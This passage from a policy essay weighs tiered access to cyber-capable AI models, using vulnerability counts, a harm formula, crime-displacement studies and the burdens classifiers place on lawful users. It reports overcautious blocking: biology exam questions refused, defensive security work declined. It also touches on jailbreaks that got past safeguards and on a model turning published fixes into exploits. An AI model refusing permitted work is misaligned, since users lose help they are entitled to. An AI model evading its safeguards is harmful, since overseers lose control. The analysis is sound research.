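A direct competitor thus needed less than a month. Since OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5 to ordinary users by May, the public may have had a model of this class before Fable 5. But attackers who could not bypass the safeguards on either company's public tier had to wait for GLM-5.3, so the gap that matters most to defenders is four and a half months.

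Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview is debatable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived." They had reason to stress the resemblance because they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted this outcome when it restricted Mythos. If Epoch's lag runs from August, GLM-5.3 is still somewhat less capable than Mythos Preview, and the lead lasted longer.

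Privileged users also got better models after April. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding flaws than its predecessors. Defenders can therefore stay ahead of attackers in tools, but a flaw they leave unrepaired becomes more dangerous once attackers can download a model able to find it.

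### The case for a head start

Glasswing is an example of differential access, a strategy of shaping who gets advanced AI tools so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The argument for it begins with a weakness in ordinary safeguards. When developers decide what to block, they tend to ask how a criminal could use an ability, and less often whether a hospital or software company needs it to protect itself.

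Blocking the ability for everyone could leave defenders worse equipped than the people attacking them. Attackers can still use open-weight models just behind the frontier, steal a closed model or, if they work for a state, develop their own.

Supporters of differential access want developers to weigh the danger of each ability against the qualities of the defender. Low-risk tools can go to everyone, and developers should promote them because many organizations lack the money or skill to adopt them on their own. Riskier tools can go to vetted users under supervision. Only a very small group should have the most dangerous abilities, but it should include some defenders. The best candidates can keep the model secure and do work that protects many others, as the makers of widely used software do.

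Restricting access has drawbacks even if the vetting works. Supervision takes staff and new technical controls, and limiting use to a small group loses much of the protection that wide use would bring. A few months' lead also helps little unless defenders can use it to make repairs before attackers catch up.

### What Glasswing found

Partners had results within weeks. By May 22, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic. Several told the company they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

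While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Privileged access explains only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes it to both more capable models and much better techniques for steering them, combining them and filtering out false reports.

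By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July. Its own scans of open-source software had added 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total had so far been rated high or critical. The Glasswing count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each stage of the open-source work, which allows a closer look at it. These were the figures on November 2.

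| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside review and may include false alarms. The counts cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, so not all of the results came from the privileged tier.

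Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of everything the models had flagged. Some of those patches were valuable. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to make a fake bank site look genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

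### Why patching limits the gain

A model can produce a list of possible flaws quickly, but people do most of the remaining work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer then has to design and release a patch, and users have to install it.

Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers who already receive a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported.

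Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing. Researchers conventionally give developers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and much of that period remained. Anthropic also thought its count left out some patches that maintainers had released without an announcement. But it conceded that Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded system.

The backlog has grown since. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws in early September and 629 in early November. Over the same two months, the company's models added 11,813 possible flaws, about 57 for every new patch. Many of these will turn out to be duplicates or minor bugs, but someone still has to check them.

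Organizations that own the code they are fixing can patch it much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, so much of this work was limited less by lack of access to Mythos than by a lack of people with the time and authority to change the code.

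The result for open-source software is modest given the timeline. Maintainers had patched 421 flaws by early September, shortly after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. Glasswing's members may have fixed many more in their own products, as Mozilla did, but the figure of 129,000 includes all verified flaws, whether or not they were fixed.

A patch can even help attackers for a while. Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before the update reaches users, and the change reveals where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how easily GLM-5.3 could use this delay. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal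 saved passwords.

This experiment implies that a successful program must deliver updates faster as well as find and patch flaws faster. Otherwise, the additional patches give attackers more hints about flaws that users' machines still have. Anthropic's count of patches does not show how many users are protected, because a released patch may still be missing from most users' machines. Anthropic advises developers to ship fixes sooner and make updates easier to install, and network defenders to spend less time testing patches before deploying them.

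Letting AI write the patches would reduce maintainers' workload, but the security companies 1Password and Veracode have warned that such patches can introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News.

### Doubts about the counts

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also called it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results support Anthropic on a different skill, carrying out attacks, at which Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of earlier models. Anthropic itself accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

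The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who has followed the project since April. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own review in May also found that severity was overrated, but by less. Reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 62.4% of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated at that level.

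Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. He cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose lead developer received five reports from Mythos. One described a real vulnerability, one described an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Anthropic later offered open-source projects a scanner whose results the projects check themselves. The curl project decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

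This dispute is partly about definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as real if its outside reviewers can confirm the bug, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need for a fix. The rate can therefore be accurate and still overstate how much useful information maintainers receive. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew. Garrity had warned that duplicates would become common if Anthropic withheld its findings while other people discovered the same flaws.

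The number of repairs is also disputed. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a figure that Poireault (2026) repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 on the same date. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may explain some of the difference, but the two records should be easier to reconcile. VulnCheck's own statistics also need care, because it describes 7,349 findings as public even though some of those ledger entries contain only a date and a code that lets outsiders verify the details later.

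VulnCheck also traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that the head start worked, since a flaw that defenders fix in time never appears in attack statistics. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know which of the flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

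These public records also miss most of what Anthropic claims for Glasswing. They mainly cover open-source software, where disclosures can be traced, while the 129,000 flaws were reported in a survey of partners. A company that repairs a flaw on its own servers often has no reason to announce it. The survey figure may be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

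## When a tier lowers total risk

Repairs by privileged users count in a tier's favor, while the harm that outsiders still do and the harm done through privileged accounts count against it. Simple algebra puts all three on one scale and makes it easier to see which matter most.

### A way to count

Suppose *M* people outside the privileged tier want to misuse a model, and each would cause harm *h* with the unrestricted version. The provider then restricts the public tier.

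- A share *a* of these people give up or fail, and cause no harm.
- A share *b* move to a substitute, such as an open-weight model, and each cause *r* times as much harm as they would have with the original.
- A share *c* get past the restriction, for instance with a jailbreak, and cause the full harm *h*.

The shares add up to 1, so the average harm per person changes from *h* to *h*(*br* + *c*).

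The privileged tier has *V* accounts. Each has a probability *q* that its owner misuses it or that somebody steals it, so about *Vq* of them cause harm *h*. The provider can choose between three policies:

- Unrestricted for all: *h*(*M* + *Vq*)
- Restricted for all: *h*(*M* + *Vq*)(*br* + *c*)
- Restricted public tier plus privileged tier: *h*[*M*(*br* + *c*) + *Vq*]

The harm *h* must mean additional harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring what a determined user gains from a model beyond what documents, search engines and ordinary software already offer. By this measure, someone who gives up on the model and carries out a crude attack that was possible without it adds nothing to the total, and a substitute no better than a search engine has *r* = 0.

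### A worked example

This example uses *h* = 1, *M* = 100, *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5, *r* = 0.4, *c* = 0.1, *V* = 10,000 and *q* = 0.001. These numbers are invented and only show how the parts fit together.

With no restrictions, the 100 outsiders cause 100 units of harm and the 10 bad privileged accounts cause 10, for a total of 110. Under restriction, 40 of the outsiders cause no harm, 50 cause 0.4 units each, and 10 cause a full unit each, for a total of 30 units. If the provider restricts the privileged users as well, their harm falls in the same proportion, from 10 units to 3, and the overall total is 33. If it leaves them unrestricted, the overall total is 40.

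The privileged tier therefore adds 7 units of harm compared with restricting everyone. It lowers total risk only if its users prevent more than 7 units of harm that they could not have prevented with the restricted model. In general, this threshold is *hVq*(1 − *br* − *c*).

The table shows what happens when one number changes and the rest stay the same.

| Case | Unrestricted for all | Restricted for all | Restricted public tier plus privileged tier | Share from privileged accounts in the tiered system | Harm the privileged tier must prevent |
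|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 110 | 33 | 40 | 25% | 7 |
| Substitute as good as the original (*r* = 1) | 110 | 66 | 70 | 14% | 4 |
| Ten times as many privileged accounts (*V* = 100,000) | 200 | 60 | 130 | 77% | 70 |

A better substitute makes restriction much less useful, since the lowest achievable total risk doubles from 33 to 66. It also lowers the threshold for the privileged tier from 7 to 4, because a dishonest customer could have done the same damage with the substitute.

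Adding accounts proportionally increases the harm that the privileged tier has to prevent. At 100,000 accounts, it has to prevent 70 units, more than twice what all the outsiders cause. A larger *q* has the same effect, as does greater harm per account. For example, 10,000 accounts that each do ten times as much damage when misused also give 130. Harm per account matters because someone who steals a privileged account may be more capable than the average misuser.

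Even then, the tiered system beats unrestricted access by 70 units, as it did with 10,000 accounts. Under these assumptions, carelessly expanding the privileged tier can make the tiered system worse than restricting everyone, but not worse than having no restrictions.

Concentration of risk is a poor measure of success by itself. In the starting case, privileged accounts cause 9% of the harm without restrictions and 25% under tiers, yet total harm falls from 110 to 40. Their share rises mainly because outsiders cause less harm.

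Restriction can increase total harm if *r* is well above 1. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the threshold is 1.8. People who move to a substitute may do more harm than before if it is about as capable and nobody supervises it, as with a downloaded model.

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones gives a rough idea of the real *r*, though the lag varies by task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed model on one biology test in August 2025. *b* depends on how many misusers can run an open-weight model, *c* depends on jailbreaks and resold accounts, and *q* depends on how well providers vet and protect their customers.

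### What more detailed models add

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) estimates the harm from cyberattacks in a similar way. It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then scales the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access, 2 for open weights, and 0.45 to 0.60 for a public API with safety filters. For trusted access, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers more easily.

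For a model at the level of Mythos Preview, this gives $67.9 billion of additional harm a year with ordinary public access, $39.3 billion with filters and $0.32 billion with trusted access. Adding a trusted tier to a filtered public one would raise the total additional harm by less than 1%, whereas privileged accounts caused a quarter of the total in the invented example.

The contrast comes almost entirely from the assumption that vetting keeps out nearly everyone dangerous. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling factors behind this assumption are their own unsourced estimates, and say that auditors would have to measure how often identity checks, monitoring and account security fail. Their model also sets the defensive benefits of AI to zero, so it can estimate the harm from a privileged tier but not whether the benefits outweigh that harm.

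The share *c* also doesn't show that safeguards usually slow people down before they stop them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats this delay as the main effect. In its example, a developer pays a red team to get harmful answers out of a protected model and records how long each answer takes. The developer then adds that time to the work a novice would need to make a dangerous pathogen, and asks experts how the chance of success depends on the time a person spends. A safeguard that people can always beat may still lower risk if beating it takes longer than the model's help saves.

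That delay can disappear if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. In a simulation of this case, risk still took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices needed time to use the model's help. This would give the developer time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. However, the three months come from example settings in what the paper calls a toy model, and an attack that needs only a few requests would leave much less time.

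All of these models leave out the harm to lawful users whom the restrictions block. Including it would make restriction look less attractive, especially when the blocked user is a defender without privileged access.

The simple model also holds *M* fixed, although better AI may encourage or enable more people to attempt attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack and estimated that AI raised the risk in seven. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and greater damage. A restriction that discourages newcomers could therefore reduce risk more than the formula predicts.

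Averages are also a poor measure of rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 units of harm adds 10 units to the expected total, the same as the ten bad accounts in the example. Most years would show no sign of this risk, and a society might reasonably accept much more than 10 units of other harm to avoid it.

### Does blocked crime simply move?

A pessimist about tiers would set *a* close to zero, assuming that anyone who wants to do harm will find another way. If the substitute also works as well as the original, restriction achieves nothing. Criminologists have argued for decades about the same assumption, which they call displacement. It holds that when someone makes a crime harder, the crime moves to another place, time, target or method.

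*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the best-known check, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach tries to make a particular crime harder or less rewarding without changing the people who might commit it. Locks and identity checks are examples, and restricting an AI model is the same kind of measure. Many of the evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review covered more than 570 observations.

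Displacement appeared in 26% of these observations. The opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or against targets that the measure did not cover, appeared in 27%. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the effects, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime. Guerette and Bowers concluded that displacement is the exception.

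However, the 26% is the share of observations in which researchers saw any displacement, not the proportion of offenders who moved, so it is not an estimate of *b*.

Little of this evidence concerns a change of tools or tactics, the kind of displacement most like switching to another model. In the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, nearly half of the observations concerned movement to another place. Only 49 concerned a change of tactics, and researchers found displacement in 11 of those.

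Later reviews of policing mostly agree with Guerette and Bowers about crime moving between places. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* found that crime fell where police concentrated their efforts and did not change significantly overall in nearby areas, though the trend there was towards diffusion of benefits. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) looked at larger areas and found no significant overall evidence of displacement or diffusion.

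*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 studies, 27 of them randomized experiments, with 78 tests of extra policing in small, high-crime areas. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, and the benefits were more likely to spread to surrounding streets than crime was to move there.

Bogotá is an important exception. *Place Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the city intensified policing and city services, crime moved to nearby streets. The results rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. Property crime moved most, but there were signs that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. One explanation the paper offers is that a state presence deters crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones. Ransomware and most other serious misuse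 of AI take planning, so Bogotá's property crime may be the better comparison.

### Who gives up and who moves on

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, motivation, familiarity and opportunity largely determine whether offenders move. Career criminals are more likely to look for an alternative than people who act on a passing opportunity, and people who want money look for something that pays about as well. Offenders also prefer methods they already know. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced check fraud, for example, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had switched to other likely crimes.

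Diffusion happens partly because offenders misjudge how far a measure reaches. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd describe offenders who are unsure how much the risk has grown and others who overestimate how far the rewards have fallen. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that extra protection for some homes on Britain's Kirkholt housing estate reduced burglaries across the whole estate. AI providers could benefit in the same way, an effect the simple model omits, if would-be misusers overestimate the monitoring and avoid requests that would have gone through.

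### Why software may differ from street crime

Switching AI models may take only a download or a new account, whereas a burglar who moves to a new district has to learn its streets and escape routes. One skilled person can also remove the obstacle for everyone else by sharing a jailbreak or a copy of an open-weight model with its safety training stripped out. Because the substitutes keep improving, a measured value of *r* may be too low six months later.

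Running and adapting the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says this concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced actors. A restriction may therefore stop many amateurs while professionals switch to open-weight models.

Online crime markets are a closer comparison than burglary. After police shut down Silk Road in 2013, newer markets for illegal goods and their customers adapted by using more encryption and decentralized payments, according to *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019).

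Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effects of a similar operation against booters. These websites let unskilled customers pay a few dollars a month to knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 of the largest booters. Just over half returned, typically within a day, but the new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. Part of that fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas. When police seized 11 services the following May, all of them returned, and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

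Many customers were unsophisticated. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address. But around a quarter of visitors tried more than one of the seized sites, so they already knew of alternatives. New booters also offered much the same service, which corresponds to *r* close to 1. Restricting a frontier model should work better than these seizures did while the available substitutes are weaker than the model.

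Traffic to the booters and the number of attacks followed very different trends. An AI company can see only the equivalent of the traffic. If dangerous requests on its public tier fall by 80%, it cannot tell from its own records whether those users gave up, which would raise *a*, or went elsewhere, which would raise *b*. If they switched to an open-weight model, researchers may find out only after an attack, if at all.

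Warnings can reduce demand as well as supply. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them is illegal. According to earlier research that Vu and colleagues cite, attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

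## What users of the public tier lose

Most people on the public tier mean no harm, but classifiers block some of their legitimate work, and those on free or cheap plans may get a weaker model for everything they ask. The formulas for total risk don't include these losses.

### What an average of 5% can hide

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch. This figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms, in which a classifier blocks a harmless request. A session with one flagged request counts the same as a session with fifty. The figure is also an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about viruses or exploits.

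Suppose people start 10,000 sessions in a day, with these invented rates:

| Type of work | Sessions | Share interrupted | Sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Biology and medicine | 300 | 80% | 240 |
| Security | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.55% | 455 |

The provider could accurately report an average block rate under 5% of sessions even if biologists lost access to the stronger model in four sessions out of five. If the classifiers blocked no one else, a group with 4% of all sessions could be blocked in every one and the average would still be under 5%.

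Anthropic's figures for another safeguard show this kind of concentration. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on how much it would help people develop frontier language models, which Anthropic withdrew within 48 hours. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limits could have weakened up to 30% of the answers they received, without their users being told.

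### Which harmless requests Fable 5 blocked

seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an independent test of Fable 5, run soon after launch, on 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exams. The tester ran each question separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

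| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology questions the tester included. The rates by subject are more useful but rough. seconds0 emphasizes that school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but with 15 questions in each group, that difference could be chance. Still, the classifier clearly did not separate coursework from dangerous research, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the launch version was intentionally this broad.

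The blocked questions also returned an error message instead of the answer from Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had promised. One such error can halt a longer job that several AI agents share, so a fallback is less disruptive than a refusal only if the user's software carries it out.

Fable 5 answered every computer security question, but those questions tested knowledge, and security staff mostly need help with code. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told TechCrunch that asking Fable to "write secure code" was enough to get a user downgraded, apparently because of the keywords (The Context, 2026). The exam results are some evidence against that explanation, because those questions also use security vocabulary. The classifier may instead have been reacting to requests for work on code. Either way, the downgrade Suiche describes affects programmers who are doing what security teams want.

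Defenders had run into similar blocks before Fable 5. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code to explain part of a worm that looked for Claude and Codex files on developers' computers. Claude Code refused and linked to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic aims to answer applications to that program within seven business days, which is too slow for someone who needs to know the same day what a worm has stolen.

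OpenAI's default safeguards blocked comparable work in May, when GPT-5.5 declined to write an attack demonstration and offered a version scanner instead. OpenAI itself described the demonstration as a defensive task, meant to confirm that a repair worked. A version scanner can't show whether the attack still succeeds. These cases show what kind of security work gets blocked, but not how often.

### Later changes to the classifiers

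Anthropic deliberately causes some false alarms by setting its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin" and says that Fable 5's was much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also limits what weak jailbreaks can achieve, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk work.

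In June, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, Anthropic's first change was to train a stricter classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said many weaker models could find the same flaws, so the change interrupted lawful programmers more often to block something that was available elsewhere.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People who wanted to understand a lab result, a symptom or a biology lesson benefited most, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical work.

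Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In the invented example, an 85% cut would reduce interrupted biology sessions from 240 to 36, but all 36 could belong to drug researchers who saw no improvement.

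Even a more precise classifier would be unreliable on some of this work. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a blood pressure drug, began with toxic components of snake venom.

Claude Code users should see around 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing or for scanning compiled programs still go to Opus models.

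Neither percentage comes with a starting rate, so they don't show how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks, and its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The company therefore has a reason to block more requests with each stronger public model, even as better classifiers reduce false alarms.

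### What an interruption costs

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. A customer who chose Fable but received an answer from Opus therefore got the cheaper model.

How much quality users lose depends on the task. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Opus 5 scored 26.9%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research, the scores were 52.6% and 29.0%. When Fable's classifier flags a biologist's request, Opus 5 answers it instead, so biologists, who have the most requests blocked, may also lose the most quality on each one. The gap in biology could be larger than the Terminal-Bench-Science scores show, because Fable 5.1 was tested with its safeguards on and Opus 5 completed any flagged biology tasks.

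Even programmers may lose some performance. Anthropic reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. The two are the same model, so the difference must come from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic thinks safeguard interventions probably lowered Fable's benchmark scores.

### Weaker models on free and cheap plans

A false alarm affects one request, but a free user gets the weaker model for every request. Some business users have been in the same position. When Fable 5 came back in July, Pro subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week. Standard Enterprise seats didn't include Fable, so employees could use it only if their company turned on extra credits.

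Benchmarks show that the models differ, but they don't show how much worse the free version answers ordinary questions about health, law or voting. To find out, researchers would have to ask the free and paid versions of one product the same questions in the same week. The election studies below compared products or models instead.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) comes closest, because it tested a free ChatGPT account. In January and February 2026, researchers collected 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search about voting in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, checked the facts against official state sources, and found no errors. A first round in late 2025 found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's, but it covered six states, so the two rounds are not strictly comparable.

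The free account made no factual errors on these questions, but a paid account might have given fuller answers. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and it mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of all answers. States United attributes the omissions to the difficulty of tracking new filings as they happen. If that is right, a stronger model would leave out fewer candidates only if it also searched better.

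ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) compared models from different companies. Overall, 29% of the answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% could have seriously misled a voter. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84% and Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, so its second place is weak evidence that a cheaper model can do well on such questions. But the companies' products also differ in ways other than model strength, such as how they search the web.

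### Seven chatbots on how to vote

In the largest of these tests, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the firm Dewey Digital questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had analyzed 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

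In an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. For 5.9%, the mistake could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About voting, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

The products also refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker can therefore get less help from the same product at the same price.

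NPR covered the findings the day before the midterms (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026), and Anthropic disputed them. A company spokesperson pointed out that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026). The nonprofit said its separate internal comparison had found Claude's API and website answers to be similar.

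Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle, because a consumer product has instructions and features that a bare API request lacks. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership through which ChatGPT shows Americans voting locations and registration details when they ask about them. Anthropic had also recently changed the default instructions for Claude on its website, but the change was meant to improve answers to people who ask whom to vote for. It would not obviously correct a registration deadline, and one of Claude's mistakes was to give deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

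The nonprofit could settle much of this by publishing the paired answers. If Anthropic is right, website users were better protected than the figures suggest, and the worse answers went to users of other companies' products built on the API. If the nonprofit is right, website users got the same errors. Either way, the results don't show whether subscribers got better answers than free users, because Gardner reports them by product, not by plan.

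### Defenders who don't fit the programs

A volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but Anthropic currently gives individuals only Defense Access, the lowest tier. Safeguards at that tier blocked nearly all of the CyScenarioBench tasks, so a maintainer who wants to check whether a reported flaw is exploitable may pass the vetting and still get a refusal. Anthropic also warns approved users that its safeguards may block work that their tier allows.

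Hospitals and local governments can apply as organizations. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an operator for Specialized Access. The two higher tiers require an Enterprise plan or an API account, so a small town on a Team plan would have to change plans to get them.

Biology has a similar divide. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects. But the program is for select institutions that have service agreements with it, which excludes a small laboratory that pays for an ordinary plan.

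Access can also depend on location. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. Those left out can still do a good deal with public models. According to Anthropic, the government of Alberta, Canada, has used Claude Code with Opus and Sonnet models since 2025 to find and fix flaws in its systems. But a provincial government has far more staff than a rural hospital, so Alberta's experience is weak evidence of how much public models help defenders who have nobody to run the tools.

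Some programs try to reach small defenders without giving them a privileged account. Through Codex for Open Source, OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits and conditional access to Codex Security, which looks for flaws, tests them in isolation and proposes fixes. Anthropic's Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.1, so its customers benefit from the restricted model without being able to prompt it freely. OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy lowers the price for hospitals and towns, but someone there still has to read the findings and install the fixes.

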